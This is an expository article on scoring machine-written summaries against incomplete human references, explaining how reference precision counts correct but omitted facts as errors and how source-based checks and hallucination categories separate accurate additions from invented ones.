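# Precision and recall in scoring generated summaries against incomplete reference summaries

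## Scoring a summary against a human reference

Automatic summarisation is the task of producing a short text that keeps the key information of a longer one. Programs, today mostly large language models, summarise news articles, scientific papers, meeting transcripts and conversations between doctors and patients. People who build or choose these programs need to tell good summaries from bad ones. Human readers judge summaries most reliably, but they are slow and expensive. To save time and money, evaluators often have a person summarise each text once, then use a program to measure how closely every machine-written summary agrees with the human one.

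The *source* is the document, record or conversation to be summarised. The *reference* is a summary that a person has written or approved, and the *generated summary* is the one being tested. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, describe a metric as something that takes the generated summary, optionally with the source or one or more references, and returns a number used as a proxy for quality. Developers also use these numbers to filter training data, to choose the best of several candidate summaries and as a reward during training, so a flaw in the metric can affect the summariser itself. *SAUCE* (2026) describes comparison with references as the more traditional of the two main approaches to evaluating summaries, the other being evaluation without a reference.

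Human references are short and often *incomplete*, meaning that a good summary of the same source could state correct things that the reference lacks. When a generated summary includes such a detail, the traditional calculation counts it as an error and penalizes it as much as an invented one.

### From text to matched facts

The natural unit for comparing the content of two summaries is the *fact*, the smallest statement that a reader can check on its own (papers also use the terms claim, nugget, content unit and atomic fact). The sentence "The council approved the bridge repair on Tuesday by seven votes to two" contains at least three facts: the council approved the repair, it did so on Tuesday, and the vote was seven to two. If the reference mentions the approval and the day but not the vote count, the first two facts are *matched* and the third is *unmatched*.

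Older metrics skip the splitting and compare words. ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), the most common metric for summaries, counts the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that the two summaries share. Its basic form divides this count by the number of n-grams in the reference, so it mainly measures recall, the share of the reference that the generated summary covers. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, divides the shared n-grams by the number in the generated text, so it mainly measures precision, the share of the generated text that the reference supports. BLEU also penalizes very short output.

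Counting shared words is a poor way to measure shared meaning. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad", which shares two words with the reference, above "consumers prefer imported cars", which shares only one but means the same thing. The paper's own metric, also called BERTScore, compares words by similarity instead of requiring exact matches. A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that reflects how the token is used in that sentence. Precision is the average similarity between each token in the generated text and the most similar token in the reference. Recall is calculated the same way, starting from each token in the reference. Because every token is paired with the closest one available, even a fact that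 appears in only one of the texts earns some credit. Zhang and colleagues tested the metric on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, but not on summaries.

Deutsch and Roth (2020), in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, used a collection in which expert annotators had marked every phrase that expressed the same piece of information in two summaries, and measured how much of each metric's score came from those phrases. On average it was 25% for ROUGE and 15% for BERTScore. Most of the rest came from stopwords and from nouns that showed only that the two summaries were about the same topic. For example, "the council rejected the repair" shares four of its five words with "the council approved the repair". A ROUGE precision of 0.5 therefore does not mean that half of the summary's facts are in the reference.

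Evaluators now tend to use an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to match, verify or grade facts. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a paper on conversations where only one side is available, uses a typical prompt. The judge lists the "concrete, specific, verifiable details" in the reference, does the same for the generated summary, and compares the two lists. A detail on both lists counts as a true positive, one found only in the reference as a false negative, and one found only in the generated summary as a false positive. The prompt does not require the judge to check the source before counting a detail as a false positive.

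### Precision, recall and the F-score

These measures come from research on document search. The chapter *Evaluation* in van Rijsbergen's textbook on information retrieval defines precision as the proportion of the retrieved material that is relevant, and recall as the proportion of the relevant material that the system retrieves. For summaries, the reference's facts take the place of the relevant documents and the generated summary's facts take the place of the retrieved ones:

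reference precision: P = matched facts in the generated summary ÷ all facts in the generated summary

reference recall: R = reference facts that the generated summary contains ÷ all facts in the reference

The numerators of precision and recall are usually equal, but they can differ because two generated facts can restate the same reference fact. *DisasterVLG* (2026), which scores written descriptions of disaster images in this way, therefore keeps a separate count for each numerator. It gives an empty description a precision of zero, and recall is undefined when the reference is empty.

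Precision needs a list of the claims in the summary, and recall needs a list of the claims in the reference. The first list doesn't show what the summary left out, so a judge that works only from it can miss omissions. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, measured this effect with answers to questions instead of summaries. Half of the test answers covered only half of the reference, so their correct label was "partially supported". GPT-4.1 gave that label to 16% of these answers when it split the answer into claims, and to 87% when it split the reference into claims and looked for each one in the answer.

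Precision and recall pull against each other. A summary consisting of one safe fact can have perfect precision, and a summary that repeats the whole source will have excellent recall. To get a single number, evaluators usually take the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

If a summary contains one fact, and that fact matches one of eight in the reference, precision is 1.00 and recall is 0.125. F1 is then 0.22, whereas the arithmetic mean would be 0.56.

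Van Rijsbergen derived a more general form for users who care more about one measure than the other (the chapter works with E, which is 1 minus F):

Fβ = (1 + β²)PR ÷ (β²P + R)

The parameter β is how many times as important recall is to the user as precision. More exactly, it is the ratio P/R at which the user would accept a small loss in one for an equal gain in the other. As β approaches zero, the score approaches precision, and as β approaches infinity, it approaches recall. At β = 1, E is the number of facts that appear in only one of the two summaries, divided by the sum of the two summaries' fact counts, so a fact that the generated summary missed counts as much as one that it added.

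### What precision takes for granted

In van Rijsbergen's account of document search, a panel of experts in the discipline assesses relevance, and the evaluator can treat the "correct" responses as known. A document counts as irrelevant because an expert judged it so. The writer of a reference summary, by contrast, wrote down what they thought important, stopped when the summary was long enough, and never judged the remaining facts in the source. To treat an unmatched fact as an error, the evaluator must also assume that the reference lists everything worth saying. Deutsch and Roth write, more generally, that reference-based metrics assume the reference has gold-standard content.

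Recall requires less of the reference than precision does, only that everything in it belongs in a summary. That assumption can fail too. *Evaluation & Hallucination Detection for Abstractive Summaries* reports that references in CNN/DailyMail, a widely used collection of news summaries, often contain leftovers such as hyperlinks and clickbait. Recall rewards a system for reproducing them. But unlike precision, recall does not count a correct statement as a mistake when the reference omits it.

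A single precision figure runs together three questions that an evaluator could ask about any fact in the generated summary:

- Is it in the reference?
- Is it in the source?
- Is it worth stating?

Reference precision measures only whether a summary's facts appear in the reference, though people tend to read it as also showing whether the source supports those facts and whether they are relevant. A summary can score low without padding or *hallucination*, the usual word for a stated fact that the source does not support. Checking whether the source supports a fact is also narrower than checking whether the fact is true, since a summary can add accurate information that was never in the source, as the same survey points out. Relevance has no fixed answer because it depends on who is reading and why.

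These questions are easy to confuse in the literature because "precision" refers to more than one comparison. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), a fact counts towards precision if a trusted source text, the abstract and plain-language summary of a medical review, supports it. Only recall uses the reviewers' own conclusions as a reference. Precision therefore answers the second question in that paper but the first in *Reading Between the Lines*, and a reader couldn't tell this from the scores alone. Labels can add to the confusion. The judge's prompt in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) uses one label, "not supported", both for claims that the comparison text contradicts and for claims that it doesn't address.

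In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026) used an LLM judge to compare machine-written meeting minutes separately with a reference and with the transcript. One of their systems scored 0.37 for completeness (reference recall), 0.47 for conciseness (reference precision) and 0.74 for faithfulness, the share of its facts that the transcript supports (*source precision*). This means that at least about 27 of every hundred facts in its minutes were in the transcript but missing from the reference. The figure is rough because the judge tended to accept facts that human annotators rejected. Still, anyone who treated the 0.47 as a measure of truthfulness would have thought the system much less truthful than the judge found it to be.

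### Three summaries with the same reference

Suppose a reference summary contains 8 facts, 5 vital and 3 optional, all found in the source. Every fact takes 75 non-space characters, so the reference has 600. Three systems summarise the source. All three state the same 6 reference facts, 4 vital and 2 optional, and differ only in what they add.

Summary A has 12 facts. Six match the reference, and the source supports four more, two of them useful and two trivial. Of the remaining two, one is true but not in the source, and the other is contradicted by the source. Summary B contains only the six matched facts. Summary C contains those six and six invented ones.

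| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the summary | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Length in characters | 900 | 450 | 900 |
| Matched facts | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Unmatched, supported by the source | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Unmatched, true but not in the source | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unmatched, contradicted by the source | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unmatched, invented | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Reference precision | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Reference recall | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
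| F1 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Fβ with β = 3 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Recall is 6 out of 8, or 0.75, for all three summaries. It counts the missing vital fact and the missing optional one equally, so a summary with 3 vital and 3 optional facts would also have scored 0.75. Precision is 6 out of 12 for A and C and 6 out of 6 for B. F1 is therefore 0.86 for B and 0.60 for A and C.

Whether B is better than A depends on the reader. Someone who wants a short, safe summary will prefer B, while someone who needs the two extra useful facts in A may accept its mistake if it isn't serious. No reader has a reason to rate A and C equally, because half of C is made up, while 10 of A's 12 facts are in the source.

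The tie also makes F1 a poor guide for developers. Suppose the developer of system A removes the contradicted fact. Precision becomes 6 out of 11 and F1 rises from 0.60 to 0.63. Removing one of the two useful facts instead would have raised F1 by the same amount. Removing all six additions turns A into B, and most of the resulting gain in F1 comes from deleting accurate statements.

One obvious response is to give recall more weight. METEOR, another metric from machine translation, does this with the formula 10PR ÷ (R + 9P), which is Fβ with β set to 3. In the example, this weighting raises A from 0.60 to 0.71 and lowers B from 0.86 to 0.77, shrinking the gap between them from 0.26 to less than 0.06. A now loses much less for its extra detail, as an evaluator who suspects that the reference is incomplete would want, but C gains exactly as much as A because the formula depends only on P and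 R, which are the same for both summaries. A larger β brings all three scores closer to 0.75, the recall they share, and in the limit neither A's extra detail nor C's six inventions lowers its score.

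## How much human references leave out, and what that does to precision

How much the tie between summaries A and C matters in practice depends on how many good facts a typical reference leaves out. Researchers have studied this by collecting many human summaries of the same text, and by asking experts to compare generated summaries with both the source and the reference.

### Fifty summaries of one article

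The most detailed count comes from *Examining the consensus between human summaries*, published in 2003. For it, van Halteren and Teufel collected 50 summaries, each roughly 100 words long, of a single BBC report of about 600 words on the killing of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. Forty of the writers were Dutch students and ten were researchers with native or near-native English. Van Halteren and Teufel split every summary into *factoids*, the smallest pieces of information that distinguish one summary in the collection from another. "The police have arrested a white Dutch man" contains five: there was an arrest, the police made it, and the suspect is white, Dutch and male. If the summaries had always given the suspect's nationality and sex together, those two factoids would have counted as one.

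A single summary contained between 32 and 55 factoids, and the whole collection contained 256. The article did not contain 87 of these. Some were true things the writers already knew, and others were misreadings. The remaining 169 were in the article, and at least one person thought each was worth including in a 100-word summary. Even the fullest summary contained only about a third of them. An evaluator who used it as the only reference would count the rest as errors if they appeared in a generated summary.

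The writers agreed on very little. Only three factoids appeared in all 50 summaries, and together they amount to "Fortuyn was murdered." Five appeared in at least 90% of the summaries, 11 in at least 75% and 19 in at least half. To build a consensus summary of about 100 words from the most common factoids, van Halteren and Teufel had to include every factoid that at least 30% of the writers had mentioned. A fact can therefore belong in the consensus summary and be missing from 70% of the references.

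The total of 256 somewhat overstates the number of distinct points, because many factoids are more or less specific versions of the same point. For example, 26 writers mentioned that Fortuyn spoke out or campaigned on immigration, 23 that he was against it, and 9 that he wanted to close the borders. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating information content by factoid analysis* (Teufel and van Halteren, 2004), separated two reasons why the count grows. A new summary can add information, or it can force the annotators to split a factoid whose parts had always appeared together. The two reasons seemed to contribute about equally.

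The follow-up also added a second text, a 573-word article on the Iraqi invasion of Kuwait, with 20 human summaries. The number of factoids showed no sign of levelling off for either article as more summaries were added. When one author used the list from the 20 human summaries to annotate 16 machine-written ones, a few factoids were still missing from the list. One of these was false (that Saudi Arabia had been invaded too), and another was that Kuwait City is the country's only sizable town. Independent annotators agreed closely on which factoids each summary contained, so the variety comes from the writers and not from careless annotation. Their kappa was 0.86 for one article and 0.87 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

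Two news articles are a tiny sample, but broader and cruder comparisons support the same conclusion. Van Halteren and Teufel cite an average word overlap of about 47% across 542 pairs of human summaries from the 2002 Document Understanding Conference, a summarisation competition. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Srivastava, Bhat and Pedanekar (2023) used a program to pick out the key phrases in each news article, then counted how many appeared in the reference and in machine-generated summaries. In CNN/DailyMail, the references contained about 32% of the key phrases on average, while summaries by three models of the time (BART, PEGASUS and BRIO) contained 40% to 46%. In XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, the references' share was only about one percentage point lower than the models'.

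This method favours the models, which copy more of the article's wording than the reference writers did, so it probably exaggerates the difference. Even so, a reference that contains fewer of the key phrases than the summaries it is used to grade is unlikely to cover everything worth saying. An evaluation against a single reference therefore penalizes a summary for important content that the reference happens to lack, which *HIGHRES* (Hardy, Narayan and Vlachos, 2019) calls *reference bias*.

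### Low precision with almost no errors

*Towards objectively evaluating the quality of generated medical summaries* (Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest demonstration of reference bias in precision scores, though it uses only ten clinical reports. They come from MTSamples, a public collection of medical transcripts. Every report comes with a short description, which served as the reference. On average, a report has 589 words and a description has 21.

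Four programs summarised each report, producing 40 descriptions in total. Lead-3 copies the first three sentences, and Bert-Ext picks sentences from anywhere in the report. Pegasus-CNN and Bart-Med can write their own sentences. Pegasus-CNN was trained to summarise on news articles, and Bart-Med on other descriptions in MTSamples.

Three general practitioners employed by Babylon Health, the company behind most of the study, read each report and its reference and counted the facts in the reference. For each generated description, they counted all the facts, those also in the reference, and those that were correct according to the report. The paper uses "accuracy" for the share of a description's facts that were correct, which corresponds to source precision.

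| System | Reference precision | Reference recall | Source precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Bert-Ext | 0.51 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Pegasus-CNN | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Bart-Med | 0.59 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The doctors found one faulty description among the 40, although reference precision alone would suggest that 41% to 68% of the facts were wrong. In that description, generated by Pegasus-CNN, a patient's weight dropped "from 201 pounds to 201 pounds" and she had lost 24 pounds in the past month. According to the report, she had lost 24 pounds in total and 3 in the past month.

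Bart-Med had the highest precision because it had learned from thousands of examples what the writers of these descriptions tend to mention. The four systems were almost equally accurate, so the differences in precision mostly reflect how closely each system's choice of facts matched the reference's.

The doctors disagreed on what counts as one fact. In a sentence about an 83-year-old diabetic woman who wanted foot care, one doctor counted two facts, another three and the third five. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was only 0.33 for the number of facts in a generated description. But it was 0.87 for both precision and accuracy, because a doctor who splits sentences finely raises the numerator and the denominator together. The gap between precision and accuracy therefore does not depend on one doctor's way of counting.

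Ten reports and three doctors are too few for a reliable estimate, and the systems chosen were likely to score high on accuracy. Lead-3 and Bert-Ext can only copy from the source, and Moramarco and colleagues noticed that the other two mostly copied as well. A program that copies whole sentences rarely gets a fact wrong, so nearly all of its unmatched facts are correct. References of 21 words are also unusually short.

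Current models compose their own sentences, which gives them more room for error. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, published in 2026, reports a result close to the 2021 one for such models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT 5.4 Nano and Qwen 3.5 27B. The models answered questions about patients' records instead of summarizing them. Their precision against the reference answers ranged from 0.17 to 0.63, but in a random sample of 50 questions, 99.2% of the facts they stated were faithful to the record.

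The closest test on actual summaries is less flattering to the models. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, had two models write discharge summaries for 200 hospital admissions from the clinical notes, with the physician's own discharge summary as the reference. An LLM judge then compared every generated fact with both the notes and the reference. The paper reports its results as counts and overlap scores, but reference precision and source precision follow from the counts:

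| | Llama-3.3-70B | Med42-v2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the generated summaries | 10,417 | 11,900 |
| Matched facts | 4,186 | 3,366 |
| Unmatched facts | 6,231 | 8,534 |
| Unmatched facts that the notes support | 3,574 | 4,829 |
| Reference precision | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Share of unmatched facts that the notes support | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Source precision | 0.65 | 0.64 |

More than half of the facts scored as errors under reference precision were in the notes, but more than 40% were not. Some of those may still be correct, because the judge accepted a fact only if the notes stated every meaningful detail of it. When the judge read the notes in pieces, it would have rejected a correct fact whose support was split between two pieces. Neither model is recent, but Dua and colleagues found the same contrast between well-supported model output and poorly supported references with two Google models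 from 2025, Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B.

The studies all found reference precision far below source precision, but the size of the gap varies. Among the facts that don't match the reference, the share that is accurate ranges from a little over half to nearly all. This share depends on the task, the system and the strictness of the judge, so an evaluator can't use the figure from someone else's study.

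### How recent papers count the extra facts

Some authors now warn about the problem when they report precision. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool that breaks scientific papers and chatbot answers into separate claims. They tested the extraction step on 50 paragraphs from one dataset and 50 abstracts from another, comparing the output with the claims listed in each dataset. Precision was 0.69 on the paragraphs and 0.63 on the abstracts. They "expect precision to be underestimated" because neither list is exhaustive, and they treat recall as the more realistic measure. When they inspected the unmatched claims by hand, most were valid.

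They don't say how many claims they inspected, and gaps in the lists are only part of the explanation. The annotators had marked whole sentences in the abstracts, whereas the tool split a sentence into several claims. Because a match required almost identical meaning, a correct piece of a marked sentence could fail to match the sentence it came from. Similarly, an evaluator comparing summaries may count a fact as unmatched even though the reference contains it, only because the two lists divide the text at different places.

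*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) applies the stricter rule, with a judge that counts every detail outside the reference as a false positive. Claude, rather than a person, wrote the references from both sides of each conversation. Claude also wrote the summaries being tested, but without seeing one speaker's words.

In one of the paper's examples, the reference for a long video call mentions one speaker's trips to "European and Asian destinations". The summary made from that speaker's words alone names Barcelona, Portugal and London. Another summary, made after a model guessed the missing half of the call, names the same three places, so the speaker very probably mentioned them. A judge that follows the prompt literally will count each name as a false positive.

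The paper mainly compares summarising the one-sided transcript directly with first having a model fill in the other speaker's turns. Direct summaries had higher precision on every dataset. That ranking probably holds despite the incomplete references, because filling in the turns introduces invented details and human raters also judged the direct summaries more accurate. Precision and accuracy happen to favour the same method here, but the precision figures still don't measure how many details were false.

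Other evaluators instruct the judge to do the opposite. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the judge not to count correct details missing from the reference as hallucinations. Only claims that contradict the reference or contain a specific, verifiable false detail count. The three place names would pass under this prompt but fail under the other.

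### From reference precision to source precision

The effect of an incomplete reference can be written as a short formula. Suppose that a generated summary contains n facts, that m of them match the reference, and that the source supports s of the unmatched ones. If the source also supports every matched fact, then

source precision = (m + s) ÷ n

Reference precision, P, is m ÷ n, so unmatched facts make up 1 − P of the summary. Let a be the share of the unmatched facts that the source supports. Then s ÷ n is (1 − P)a, and

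source precision = P + (1 − P)a

Four of summary A's six unmatched facts are in the source, so its source precision is 0.50 + 0.50 × 4/6 = 0.83, or 10 facts out of 12. For summary C, a is zero, so source precision stays at 0.50. Summary B has no unmatched facts, so its source precision stays at 1.00. A's two trivial facts count in full because the formula measures only whether the source supports a fact, not whether readers would want it.

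The formula can separate A from C only because *a* adds information from outside the reference. No weighting of precision and recall could separate them. To estimate *a*, someone has to check unmatched facts against the source, although a random sample is enough. An evaluator who checks none of them knows only that source precision is between P and 1.

Even that range depends on the assumption that the source supports all the matched facts. It may not, because people who write references sometimes include things that they know from elsewhere or get wrong; *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in each of the 98 clinician-written notes that it audited. In the data from Dua and colleagues, the judge found no support in the notes for 23% of Llama's matched facts and 19% of Med42's. The formula therefore gives 0.74 and 0.69,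 when the measured values are 0.65 and 0.64. If b is the share of matched facts that the source supports, the full version is

source precision = Pb + (1 − P)a

### When the ranking survives and when it reverses

Many evaluators only want to know which of two systems is better, and can live with scores that are too low if they are too low for both. Whether they can rely on the order is easier to see from the share of unsupported facts. If the source supports all the matched facts, that share is

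1 − source precision = (1 − P)(1 − a)

If two systems have the same a, and it is below 1, the one with higher reference precision also has higher source precision, but by a smaller margin. With a at 0.9 for both, a difference of 0.15 in reference precision corresponds to a difference of only 0.015 in source precision. The two models that wrote the discharge summaries have almost identical values of a. Llama's lead shrinks from 0.12 in reference precision to 0.02 in source precision, partly because more of its matched facts lacked support.

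The order can reverse when a differs. Take one system with a reference precision of 0.50 and an a of 0.9, and another with 0.65 and 0.3:

first system: 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.95

second system: 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.76

Reference precision puts the second system clearly ahead, although about a quarter of its facts have no support in the source, compared with one in twenty for the first. The first system doesn't need an a as high as 0.9 to win. Anything above 0.51 is enough. In general, a system with lower reference precision (P₁) has higher source precision than its rival (P₂) when

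(1 − a₁) ÷ (1 − a₂) < (1 − P₂) ÷ (1 − P₁)

In this example the right-hand side is 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 0.70, so the first system wins if the unsupported share of its unmatched facts is less than 70% of the second system's.

Two versions of one model that write summaries of similar length will probably have similar values of a, so reference precision may rank them correctly. It is riskier to compare a program that copies sentences with one that writes freely, or a model trained on the references with one that never saw them. Training on references raises P, as it did for Bart-Med, because the model learns which facts the writers tend to choose, but it does not necessarily make the model's other facts more accurate.

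### Why detailed summaries lose most

The reference's length limits precision. If every matched fact corresponds to a different fact in the reference, a summary with n facts can't score above r ÷ n against a reference with r facts. With the 8-fact reference of the worked example, the maximum precision is 0.67 for a summary of 12 facts and 0.33 for one of 24, even if every statement is correct and useful. If system B adds 12 source facts that the reference omits to its 6 matched ones, its source precision stays at 1.00, but its reference precision falls from 1.00 to 0.33, below the 0.50 of summary C, half of which is invented.

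Specific facts are also less likely than general ones to appear in any one reference. Of the 50 summaries of the Fortuyn article, 52% mention that he spoke out or campaigned on immigration, but only 18% mention that he wanted to close the borders. A system that states his exact position therefore runs a greater risk of losing precision than one that stays vague, whichever version the reader would prefer.

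*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) describes a method that runs into this problem by design, because it only adds content and never deletes any. It compares a draft clinical note with the session transcript and adds points that the draft missed. Recall rose in every condition, but precision could fall. The paper attributes the loss to the short references, which were therapists' notes with a median length of 881 characters, and reports that the transcripts support most of the added claims. A developer who looked only at precision could have rejected the method for adding supported points that the references left out.

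A bigger test set does not remove this penalty. Averaging over many documents evens out differences in what reference writers omit, such as one leaving out the vote count and another the date. But if all the references are short, a detailed system loses points on every document, so its average score is also lower.

### Scoring one human reference against another

Evaluators can measure how serious the problem is in their own data by asking a second person to summarise some of the same sources under the same instructions. They then score that summary with the same fact splitting and judge they use for machine summaries. Scoring the pair in both directions helps, especially if one writer is more concise. If competent people reach a precision of only 0.50 against each other, a system's score of 0.50 does not indicate a particular weakness.

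*GUMSum* (2023), a collection of summaries in 12 genres from news to video blogs, includes a similar test with word-based metrics. Writers must keep each summary to one sentence of at most 380 characters, should give the participants, time, place and manner of events, and may not replace the text's words with synonyms. Even under these tight rules, second human summaries of 24 documents scored only 38.9 out of 100 against the first ones on ROUGE-1, which compares single words, and 12.7 on ROUGE-2, which compares pairs of adjacent words.

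A system can score about as well as a person and still write worse summaries. A model trained on other summaries in the collection scored 37.3 and 12.0, almost level with the second writer, but 12 linguistics students who compared the summaries with the full texts preferred the human-written one 83% of the time. The human score is therefore useful for interpreting a low score, but much less useful as a target. The second person's unmatched facts also need checking, because people make mistakes too. About a third of the factoids in the Fortuyn summaries were not in the article.

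A second set of references also shows whether the ranking of systems depends on who wrote the references. Van Halteren and Teufel ranked their 50 summaries by F-score against one human summary, then against another. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.20 over pairs of human summaries. Individual pairs ranged from −0.51 to 0.85. For the Kuwait article the average was 0.48. Each of these rankings comes from a single document, so averaging over many documents should make the order more stable. If two sets of references still rank the systems differently after averaging, the scores can't show which system is better.

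More references per document also help, particularly if the evaluator weights each fact by how many references contain it, as the pyramid method does. With this kind of weighting, Teufel and van Halteren had to base each ranking on 11 summaries of the Kuwait article for two rankings to correlate at 0.8 on average, and on 19 for a correlation of 0.9.

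## Sorting the facts that the reference does not contain

The share *a* divides unmatched facts into those the source supports and those it does not. This division is enough to correct a precision score but too coarse for deciding what to fix in a system. The unsupported group can contain both a correct date from the model's training data and an invented drug allergy. The size of the supported group depends on how much inference the evaluator allows, and the group can include facts that no reader wanted.

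### A procedure for each unmatched fact

The evaluator must first decide what counts as the source. The therapists' notes in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* include claims that the session transcript does not support, because the therapists also watched and handled the patient, took measurements and read the chart. If a system's input also includes the chart, then the chart is part of the source, and a judge that sees only the transcript will misclassify facts that came from the chart.

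The evaluator then asks these questions about each unmatched fact, stopping at the first yes:

1. Is it in the source, in the same words or others? Then it is *stated*.
2. Does it follow from what is in the source? Then it is a *fair inference*.
3. Does it conflict with the source, or with reliable evidence from elsewhere? Then it is *contradicted*.
4. Does reliable evidence from elsewhere confirm it? Then it is *true but outside the source*.

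A fact that gets four noes is *unverifiable*.

To answer the second question, it helps to ask whether the fact could be wrong even if everything in the source were right. If a report gives the dates on which a bridge closes and reopens, the length of the closure follows from them. A patient who describes burning stomach pain in a transcript may well have an ulcer, but everything in the transcript could also be true of a patient without one.

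Unverifiable facts need their own category because a failed search does not prove a fact false. *HAD* (2025) classifies hallucinations to train models to detect them. It similarly separates output that contradicts established knowledge from output that reliable sources can neither confirm nor disprove, such as an unverified quotation from a real person.

Whether a reader would want the fact is a separate question, and it applies to stated facts as much as to the others. To run summary A through the procedure, suppose that the source is a report on a council meeting about a bridge repair, and that A's six unmatched facts are these:

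| Unmatched fact in A | Evidence | Category | Would a reader want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vote was seven to two | In the source | Stated | Yes |
| The bridge will close for six weeks | The source gives the closing and reopening dates | Fair inference | Yes |
| The meeting began at 7 pm | In the source | Stated | No |
| The clerk read out the previous minutes | In the source | Stated | No |
| The bridge dates from 1931 | Not in the source, but county records confirm it | True but outside the source | Depends on the reader |
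| Work starts in May | The source gives June | Contradicted | Only if corrected |

The share of A's 12 facts that pass now depends on which categories the evaluator accepts. Counting the six matched facts, 9 of the 12 pass (0.75) if only stated facts are accepted, 10 (0.83) if fair inferences are too, and 11 (0.92) if true outside facts are also accepted. All three rules score A above Summary C, which stays at 0.50 because its six inventions are all contradicted or unverifiable.

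Even trained people make mistakes in this kind of sorting. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), 18 annotators checked answers to questions, sentence by sentence, against source texts that were sometimes very long. After two rounds of training, an individual annotator's label was correct about 77% of the time, and a label that two annotators agreed on was correct 89% of the time. For part of the data, the researchers therefore started with two annotators per answer and added up to four more when the first two disagreed.

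### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Many papers describe unsupported facts with two terms that *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) applied to summaries. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents material from the source, while an *extrinsic* hallucination adds material that a reader could not infer from it. Paraphrases and inferences count as neither.

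One of their examples is a BBC article that reports Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London and names Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. One system called Khan a "former London mayor". The name and the office are both in the article, but the article does not connect them this way, so the hallucination is intrinsic. Another system gave the year of the election as 2016, which is correct but not in the article, so this hallucination is extrinsic. The two terms describe where the material came from, not whether it is true. Maynez and colleagues use the term *factual hallucination* for correct information that is not in the source.

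Usage has since shifted. Chen and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the source and extrinsic if it cannot be verified from the source. The excerpt that Maynez and colleagues print does not rule out that Khan had served an earlier term, so the same error would probably be extrinsic under the newer definition. Anyone comparing published rates of the two kinds needs to check which definition each paper uses.

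Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark the unsupported passages in summaries of 500 articles from XSum, a collection of BBC articles. They counted a summary as hallucinated if all three annotators had marked at least one of the same words. By that standard, 73% to 79% of the summaries from four systems contained a hallucination, and so did 77% of the human references. The references are the journalists' own opening sentences, which often contain facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. A model trained on these pairs also learns to add facts that are not in the article.

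In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the hallucinated system summaries were true. The best system, BERTS2S, hallucinated in 73.1% of its summaries. Only 7.8% of all its summaries contained hallucinations but were judged true by all three annotators. The paper reports that over 90% of this system's hallucinations were erroneous, although these two figures give 89%. For the other three systems, the share was between 93% and 97%.

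These percentages refer to whole summaries. A summary with one correct addition and one false one counts as erroneous, and so does a summary that two annotators thought true and the third did not. The summary with the correct year shows what this can hide, because it also mentions a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin, who does not exist. (It came from a fifth system, which the researchers left out of the human evaluation.)

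### Why another study found half of the additions true

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) got a much more favourable result on the same collection in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. They labelled each of the 2,838 entities, such as names, places, dates and numbers, in 800 summaries by BART, a newer model. The article supported about two thirds of the entities. Of the rest, 441 were absent from the article but true, 421 were absent and false or unverifiable, and 55 were intrinsic errors. In one summary, BART turned the article's "Mr Juncker" into "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which is correct and helps a reader who does not know the name.

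The unit of counting explains part of the difference. If every summary adds two facts and each has an even chance of being true, half of the added facts are true but only a quarter of the summaries have both right. Cao and colleagues also left intrinsic errors out of their experiments, which raises the share of hallucinated entities that are true from 48% to 51%. They counted unverifiable entities as false, which lowers the share. BART may also have learned more facts than the earlier systems. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much each of these matters.

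Looking up every entity by hand is slow, so Cao and colleagues built an automatic test from two probabilities. They blank out an entity, *e*, and have a language model fill the gap. The *prior* probability is how likely the model is to produce the entity when it sees only the rest of the summary, *c*. The *posterior* probability comes from a model that also sees the source, *S*:

prior = P(e | c)

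posterior = P(e | c, S)

For an entity of several tokens, the model multiplies the tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. The researchers expected that reading the source would add little evidence for a false entity, so its prior and posterior probabilities would both stay low. A true addition can have a high posterior even though the source lacks it, because the rest of the story makes it likely. Their classifier compares each entity with labelled examples, using these two probabilities and whether the entity appears in the source, then assigns the most common label among the 20 nearest examples.

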